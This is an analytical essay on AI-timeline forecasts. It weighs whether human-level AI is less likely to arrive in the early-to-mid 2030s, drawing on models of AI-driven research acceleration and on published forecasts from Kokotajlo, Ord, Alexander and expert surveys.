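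Staff give higher estimates of the speed-up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a METR survey in which technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's researchers estimated a factor of about four for Claude Mythos Preview, a figure Cunningham and colleagues consider very likely too high. METR says in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that such surveys seldom produce well-calibrated answers, but it also criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before AI automates all of it.

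OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction that would take a skilled researcher a few days. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites the same report as saying that by mid-August, OpenAI's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human staff. OpenAI acknowledged that more compute may explain part of the change and that people still had to steer the work. A day of an agent's running time may also produce much less than a day of a researcher's work.

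These measures show that AI's role is growing quickly, but not that research is moving at several times its former pace. In August 2025, METR asked forecasters whether effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predictions, gave it 8%. If the overall pace tripled at the start of 2029, developers would do eleven years' work from 2027 through 2031 instead of five. Human-level AI would then arrive by the end of 2031 if it would otherwise have arrived between 2032 and 2037, but if it would have arrived later in the middle years, it would still come after 2031.

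### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

If compute growth slows, the timing of human-level AI depends heavily on whether AI can keep speeding up progress anyway. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, where better AI makes research faster even if the number of human researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. If AI can't do this, progress slows under those conditions because ideas get harder to find.

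They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. Acceleration sustains itself if

a × b × c > 1,

where a is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, b is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point, and c is the number of ECI points gained when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so a is 1. From past models they estimate c at 6.5. Each extra ECI point therefore has to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

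Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. If productivity has quadrupled since then, each point has added about 9%, or 4% if it has only doubled. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", although it seems to be getting stronger.

The result depends on uncertain figures. Another cited estimate is that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort were still tripling, that would lower the required gain to about 7% per point, and the 9% estimate would exceed it. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the requirement. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally grew a hundredfold in six months.

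Even if compute growth slows, AI would keep improving, so feedback that is below the threshold today could cross it later, in 2036 as easily as in 2030. For human-level AI to be very unlikely to arrive in the middle years, the feedback would have to cross the threshold before the slowdown or stay below it for at least fifteen years afterwards.

Cunningham and colleagues describe how an acceleration could begin and then stop, which they call a growth spurt. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use half the compute. If AI makes one of them a hundred times more efficient, the run still needs 50.5% of its original compute, and further gains in that process save almost nothing. Some improvements also have low limits. For example, a program that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can at most double that efficiency.

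A spurt may also be confined to abilities that are useful for AI research. Computers can check the results of much of that research, but human-level AI must also do jobs whose results are harder to judge. Such a spurt would explain fast progress in the early years followed by a long wait, but it would rarely produce human-level AI before 2032. A spurt makes the early years more likely than the middle ones only if it is big enough to produce human-level AI in many cases and ends abruptly in the rest.

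### How chance spreads out the dates

Li and colleagues model what happens if AI does all AI research and its ideas arrive at random. Each idea multiplies the software's capability A, and the rate at which new ideas arrive is proportional to A^ε. They use ε = 0.39, calculated from another group's central estimates. If every idea doubles capability, the average wait for the next one shrinks each time to 2^−0.39, or 76.3%, of the previous wait. Starting from 4.5 months, the average waits add up to

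4.5 / (1 − 0.763) = 19 months.

Infinitely many ideas then arrive in a finite time, which the paper calls an explosion. This infinity isn't a prediction about real software, because it means the model has broken down.

An actual wait cannot be shorter than zero, but it can last several times its average. The first three waits account for more than half of the expected total, and the later ones are too short to make up for a slow start. The distribution of possible dates therefore has a longer tail on the late side.

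The next table keeps the initial rate of progress the same, so larger ideas arrive less often.

| Each idea raises capability by | Average time to explosion | Middle 90% of outcomes | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

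If progress depends on a few large ideas, the wait for one of them can determine when human-level AI arrives, whereas lucky and unlucky waits for many small ideas largely cancel out. The average wait for the first tenfold idea is fifteen months, so one unlucky wait can add years. If AI took over all AI research in 2030, this variation would push some possible arrival dates past 2031 and partly fill any gap in the early 2030s.

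Uncertainty about the strength of the feedback has a larger effect. In this model, an explosion happens only if extra research effort speeds up discovery more than the growing difficulty of new ideas slows it down. Using a range from earlier research, Li and colleagues put the chance of this at 74%. The median time to explosion in those cases is 17 months, but 15% take more than five years because the feedback is only just strong enough. Their assumptions imply a 63% chance of an explosion within five years of AI taking over all the research, an 8% chance in the following fifteen years, and a 28% chance that it happens later or never.

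That distribution has a single peak and puts little probability on the middle years. But the model counts time from full automation, which Anthropic says it hasn't reached in any area. Research also continues in the cases without an explosion, so many of them could still produce human-level AI in the middle years. The model leaves out limits on compute and data, and Li and colleagues say their figures are not forecasts. They also show that any fixed delay between finding an idea and putting it to use prevents the explosion, although growth can still be extremely fast.

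Forecasters may not know in time which path they are on. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that self-amplifying progress can begin before anyone sees an acceleration, and that progress can be rapid without being self-amplifying. Li and colleagues consider an observer who sees every idea arrive and knows the initial rate. If each idea doubles capability, the observer needs nine ideas to distinguish an explosion from steady growth with a 5% error rate. By then, fewer than two months remain on average.

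### Erdil's case for a longer wait

Ege Erdil doubts that software research can advance faster than everything else. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, he argues that it needs growth in the physical economy as well as the experimental compute and real-world data mentioned earlier. He also expects the first AI systems that can do all remote work to use compute no more efficiently than human brains, and to be not much faster than people. If so, replacing remote workers would take at least as much compute as their brains use.

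In a hypothetical example where AI replaces a hundred million remote workers and each copy needs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the total is 10²³ FLOP/s. That is 400 times the speed of the cluster described earlier, which had room for 250,000 copies. Companies would need years to build that much hardware. But Erdil is estimating when AI will replace a whole workforce, and human-level AI as defined here could exist well before there is enough hardware for that many copies.

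His critics reply that AI companies don't have to automate the whole economy first. Even 250,000 copies would far outnumber OpenAI's employees, and companies could pay extra to run some of them ten times faster. But those copies would occupy chips that researchers need for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

One critic asked Erdil's supporters to imagine that everyone's brain ran fifty times slower. Technology would surely advance more slowly, the critic argued, so making minds much faster should speed it up. This doesn't follow if research needs people and compute in fixed proportions. For example, if a lab has ten researchers and ten machines, losing five researchers halves its output, but adding ten doesn't increase it. Another participant answered that it would be a strange coincidence if AI companies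 already had almost exactly as many researchers as their compute could support.

They also disagreed about the physical economy. One suggested that automated research could be used to design organisms that double in mass every two days and assemble themselves into robots, so ordinary factories would not be needed. A sceptic replied that some faults in a living machine appear only after weeks or months, whereas a programmer can fix and test software within hours.

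Planned Obsolescence, a blog about advanced AI, points out that people who expect AI to transform science slowly should probably also expect to wait longer for AI that can automate it. Uncertainty about bottlenecks such as chips and data therefore makes both early and late arrival of human-level AI more likely. A forecast should still give the middle years some probability, because these shortages can ease gradually through the 2030s.

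The argument for a gap requires growth in compute and research effort to slow, and one of Erdil's critics expects that to happen around 2029 if human-level AI hasn't arrived by then. He gave a 25% to 30% chance of human-level AI within three years, and a 65% to 70% chance that all remote work will be automated within ten. If the two milestones are close enough to compare, his estimates average 8% to 10% a year for the first three years and still 5% to 6% a year for the next seven.

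## What published forecasts give the middle years

Most forecasters publish only a few cumulative probabilities. Subtracting each from the next and dividing by the number of years between them gives an average probability per year. Showing a dip in the middle years requires at least three periods with known start and end dates, and a median alone gives only one.

### What each forecast gives the three periods

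Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts comes closest to what the test needs, because Ord's *Broad Timelines* divides most of it into four-year presidential terms. The average probability falls from about 10% a year for the rest of the current term to 9% in the next and 3% in the one after. His 90% point is after 2050, so the fourteen years from 2037 to 2050 share less than 14%, and the average falls again to under 1% a year.

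In June 2026, Alexander forecast on Astral Codex Ten when AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gives a 25% chance by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. That averages 17 percentage points a year until the end of 2027, then 3.6 a year until 2034 and 2.3 a year until 2045. He gives no dates for the last 25%, so it could in principle include a second peak, but he explains it mostly as an allowance for being fundamentally wrong, which is no reason to favour any particular decade. His "modal scenario" is AGI in 2031, which is hard to reconcile with a 25% chance before 2028 unless he means the most typical story rather than the most likely year.

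Ord forecasts when we will have AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. He gives a 10% chance that it arrives within three years, 20% within five years, 50% by 2038 and 90% within a century. The probability per year averages 3% until 2029, 5% for the next two years, 4% from then until 2038, and 0.5% after that. These yearly probabilities form a single hump, which covers the first half of the middle years.

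The largest sample is in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The 1,714 who answered the question about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. The newest round, with the 2042 median, came out in September 2026, but its 1,580 respondents had answered in December 2024, according to Portfolio.

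The bracketed figures in the table are averages per year. Interpolation between published points assumes that probability is spread evenly between them. Any probability a 2026 forecast gave to the rest of that year counts with the early years.

| Forecast | Early years | Middle years | Late years | Could a dip show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, earlier in 2026 | 54% (11%) | 32% (2.1%) | 14% | Yes, and there is none before 2050 |
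| Alexander, June 2026 | 39% (8%) | 36% (2.4%) | 25% | Yes, and there is none before 2045 |
| Ord, 2026 | 20% (4%) | 34% (2.2%) | 46% | Yes, and there is none |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 answers | 10% (2.1%) | 30% (2.0%) | 52% | No, two points |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 answers | – | – | – | No, median only (2042) |
| Erdil, full automation of remote work | – | – | – | No, median only (2045) |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | – | – | – | No, median only (2050) |

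The 2023 survey's row adds up to 92% because respondents put the other 8% on years that have now passed.

None of the four forecasts that can be divided this way makes the middle years the least likely period. Kokotajlo and Alexander give less probability to the late years, and Ord and the survey respondents give less to the early years. All four forecasts are front-loaded, with more probability per calendar year in the early years than in the middle ones, although the survey's difference is negligible. Ord says the Metaculus community's curve has the same general shape as Kokotajlo's. The illustrative curve by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, which Patel adopted as his own, also has that shape.

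The newest forecast has too few points for a table row. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, as Mowshowitz quotes them in *Quickly, There's No Time*. That puts at least 35% in the early years, or 7% a year, and leaves at most 65% for the middle years, or 4.3% a year. The range doesn't show how they divide the remainder between the middle and late years.

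Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel questions need a separate caution because they ask members to predict each other's answers. After criticism, *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* changed how it presents one such result. It now reports that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will say in 2030 that progress most closely matches a "rapid" scenario, which is different from a 23% chance of rapid progress. A panellist might be certain about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. Percentiles from such a question would mix uncertainty about AI with expected disagreement over labels.

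### Whether the disagreement is between people or within each forecast

Grace and colleagues collected more detail than their summary shows. They asked half the respondents for the years in which the chance of human-level AI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half usually for the chance 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. Three points are enough to show a dip in one person's forecast. Suppose a respondent expects a 10% chance after 3 years, 50% after 30 and 90% after 50. The chance rises by an average of 3.3 percentage points a year in the first stretch, 1.5 in the middle and 2 in the last, so this person thinks arrival is least likely, per year, in the middle stretch.

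The researchers would have smoothed out that dip when they fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points, before averaging the fitted curves. A gamma distribution has at most one peak, so any second peak in a respondent's answers is lost, and two peaks in the published average could come only from disagreement between people. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) makes the anonymised individual answers public, so anyone can count the respondents whose original points dip. For those asked about fixed years, the period between 10 and 20 years ahead is 2033 to 2043, which lies wholly inside the middle years.

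Anyone who charts these medians together will have to allow for the wording of the question. The researchers randomly assigned respondents to one of two versions. Respondents asked to name dates put the 50% chance 17 years away, while those asked for probabilities by fixed years put it 34 years away. The chart might therefore show one cluster around 2040 and another around 2057 even if the two groups held the same views about AI.

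There may also be real camps among researchers. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found those in universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies. The AI Impacts survey probably under-represents company researchers. Its organisers invited people who had published at six academic venues, where the companies now publish less, and only about 10% replied. If company researchers expect earlier dates, a survey that included them in proportion to their numbers might have a higher early peak.

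The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers shows how answers vary from person to person, though it is small and uses a loose definition of AGI. According to Playtech, 24.3% of respondents expected AGI within two years, or about 12% per year, and another 19.4% expected it in three to five years, or 6.5% per year. That leaves 30%, not counting those who said AGI already exists or never will. Years six to ten would need 32% to match the rate for years three to five, so a second cluster could only come later.

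Respondents to the same poll did not divide neatly into those who trust present methods and expect AGI soon, and those who think a new idea is needed and expect it late. While 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, 66% said it exists already or will within five years, so at least 18% of the sample must have said both. Some researchers evidently either expect the breakthrough soon or judge what already exists by a different standard when asked what is missing.

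### Why averaging tends to fill a dip

A forecaster who isn't sure which model of AI progress is right can average several, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be right. Her probability for any year is then at least as large as any one model's probability for that year multiplied by its weight. If she gives 20% weight to a model in which human-level AI has a 5% chance of arriving in 2036, her own forecast for 2036 is at least 1%, even if the chance is zero in every other model. Her forecast can have a deep dip in the middle years only if she is confident that every model with much probability in those years is wrong.

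The forecasts of Kokotajlo, Alexander and Ord use different definitions, but their average falls over time with no dip in the middle years. It gives a probability of 7.5% a year in the early years, 3.9% a year from 2032 to 2036 and 1.4% a year from 2037 to 2046.

Uncertainty about one input can do the same. In the earlier case, human-level AI needs up to twelve more orders of magnitude of effective compute, each equally likely to be enough. Effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year until growth drops abruptly to 0.2. If the forecaster knows the drop will come at the start of 2032, she gives the three periods 42%, 25% and 33%, so the middle period is the least likely. If she thinks the drop is equally likely to come at the start of any year from 2029 to 2036, her shares are 37%, 33% and 30%. She still expects an abrupt slowdown, but her uncertainty about its date spreads the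 effect over several years, and the middle period is no longer the least likely.

Averaging doesn't help when all the models share the reason for the dip. If every model has compute growth collapsing around 2030, as Patel expects, and includes nothing to replace it, their average will drop then too. Adding more such models makes the dip look better supported than it is, because one mistaken assumption would affect them all. And if each model's forecast covers a narrow range of dates, far from the others, averaging them creates a dip that none of them had.

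The result also depends on whether one averages probabilities or dates. Grace and colleagues averaged the probabilities for each date, which preserves any peaks the individual curves produce together. Averaging the dates instead can create a peak where no forecaster has one. If one forecaster is confident of 2030 and another of 2055, the average of their medians falls between 2042 and 2043, which both consider very unlikely. A panel's published median can mislead in the same way.

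### Ord's case for a wide forecast

Ord thinks most people should have "broad timelines" rather than short or long ones. One reason is that well-informed people disagree by decades. Anyone who settles on a narrow range has to assume that peers who disagree almost never see things more clearly, when between equals this should happen about half the time. Many of these people also work in different fields, and outsiders are not well placed to judge their evidence and rules of thumb. Another reason is that the forecasters themselves are unsure. In Epoch AI's 2023 collection of leading estimates, every forecast had at least fifty years between its 10% and 90% points.

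The first reason is weaker if some forecasters have earned more trust than others. It would also hold if some forecasters were confident that human-level AI will come very soon, the rest were confident that it will come much later, and none expected it in between, so it is his second reason that supports giving the middle years some probability.

Some people accept the wide forecast but argue that work should still concentrate on early arrival, because that is when the world would be least prepared. Ord partly agrees. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge much more against early dates, and he accepts that safety work done now is worth more because so few people do it. But he suspects that the specialists already working on AI risk are betting on early arrival rather than hedging against it.

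How much to bet on early arrival depends on how much more valuable the early work is. Ord gives a 20% chance that AI arrives within five years and an 80% chance that it arrives later. On those numbers, work that helps only if AI arrives early is the better choice if it does more than four times as much good, when it helps, as work that helps only if AI arrives later. Kokotajlo's earlier forecast put 54% on the early years, so on his numbers the early work can do slightly less good and still come out ahead.

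Ord's argument for slower projects relies on their effects compounding. For example, more than 10,000 people have joined the charity Giving What We Can since he co-founded it in 2009. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to have results, it is still their best option about half the time after allowing for AI. The middle years matter a lot here, as he gives a 30% chance that human-level AI arrives from 2032 to 2038, just after a five-year project started now would begin to have an effect. If arrival were much less likely in those years, such a project would tend to take effect either too late or decades before AI arrived.

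The world would also be different if human-level AI arrived in 2035. Ord thinks that the leading companies may have changed by then, that China may have had thirteen years to build its own chip industry under export controls, and that the technology itself may be different, since there were no large language models nine years ago. Plans tailored to today's companies and politicians would suit an early arrival but might be useless for one in the middle years.

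### A forecast with a sudden rise

In 2020, the machine-learning researcher Alex Irpan gave a 10% chance that AI would match or exceed people at almost all economically valuable work by 2035, and a 50% chance by 2045. That averages about 0.7 percentage points a year for the first fifteen years and 4 points a year for the next ten. His forecast therefore ran contrary to the view that human-level AI will come either soon or much later, since it put a higher yearly chance on the middle years than on the early ones.

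One reader objected that such a jump implies a fairly strong view of how the next twenty years will go, and that the forecast should give the first fifteen a probability much higher than 10%. Another pointed out that Irpan attributed most progress to computing power, which was about to become far cheaper while budgets grew a thousandfold. Readers also plotted the forecast, and one suspected that many people would revise their timelines after seeing them plotted.

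The first objection applies equally to a second peak in the 2050s. In a January 2024 update, Irpan gave 10% by 2028, 25% by 2035 and 50% by 2045. That averages 2% a year through 2028, 2.1% a year from 2029 to 2035, and 2.5% a year from 2036 to 2045. He had moved probability from 2036–2045 to earlier years, which removed the jump but left his median at 2045.

### How forecasts have moved

Most forecasts have moved towards earlier dates. The AI Impacts median was 2061 in the 2016 survey, about 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the answers from 2024. Ord reports that within five years the average Metaculus forecast fell from about fifty years away to about five. Sarma and colleagues find the same shift in surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models. They treat this agreement as evidence that the shift is real, but warn that all the methods have serious weaknesses.

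Between 2022 and 2023, the median in the survey by Grace and colleagues moved from the late years into the middle years. In 2022, respondents gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2060, which puts about 19% in the middle years. In 2023, those dates were 2027 and 2047, which puts 30% there. The share in the early years rose much less, from about 7% to 10%, so most of the probability that left the late years moved to the middle years.

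That shift is hard to trace to particular achievements, because respondents' expectations for specific tasks moved much less than their general ones. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 tasks they moved later. Respondents in 2023 gave later dates than those in 2016 for 15 of the 18 milestones that could be compared.

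The AI Futures Project, by contrast, pushed its forecasts later and then brought them forward again. Around the start of 2026, it moved its forecast for fully autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and set 2034 as its date for superintelligence, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought a one-year time horizon at 80% reliability would be enough, rather than the three years he had previously required. In August, Lifland and colleagues described their timelines as slightly shorter again. In November, Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

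Past revisions to a forecast don't by themselves justify another in the same direction. A forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year already has a reason to choose it now, so well-made revisions should be about as likely to move the date later as earlier. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters have been correcting too little each time.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that most forecasters underestimated AI progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own projections, which assumed the trend would continue, were also too slow. This is a reason to put more trust in forecasts of earlier arrival when predicting what AI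 will do in the next year or two. It doesn't test predictions about the 2030s, because a forecaster could be right about the current pace of progress and wrong about how long it will last.

The evidence behind the November revision is also disputed. METR had sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks, and they estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of AI. They would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worries that some people are overreacting.

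In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the method relies on benchmarks biased towards tasks that a computer can mark. He also cites records of real work inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completed much shorter tasks than the forecasts assume. Between June and October, the length of task that AI could complete at 80% reliability inside OpenAI grew far more slowly than METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. If Naam is right, some of the probability that moved into 2027 should move later, most naturally into the next ten or fifteen years.

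Moving a forecast earlier can add probability to the middle years or remove it, depending on where the forecast started. The survey respondents began with most of their probability in the late years, so moving earlier shifted some of it into the middle years. Kokotajlo began with most of his in the early years. If the November range of 35% to 65% replaces the small share he had put before 2028, and everything later shrinks in proportion, the middle years drop from 32% to between 12% and 24%. The late years drop from 14% to between 5% and 10% and remain the least likely period.
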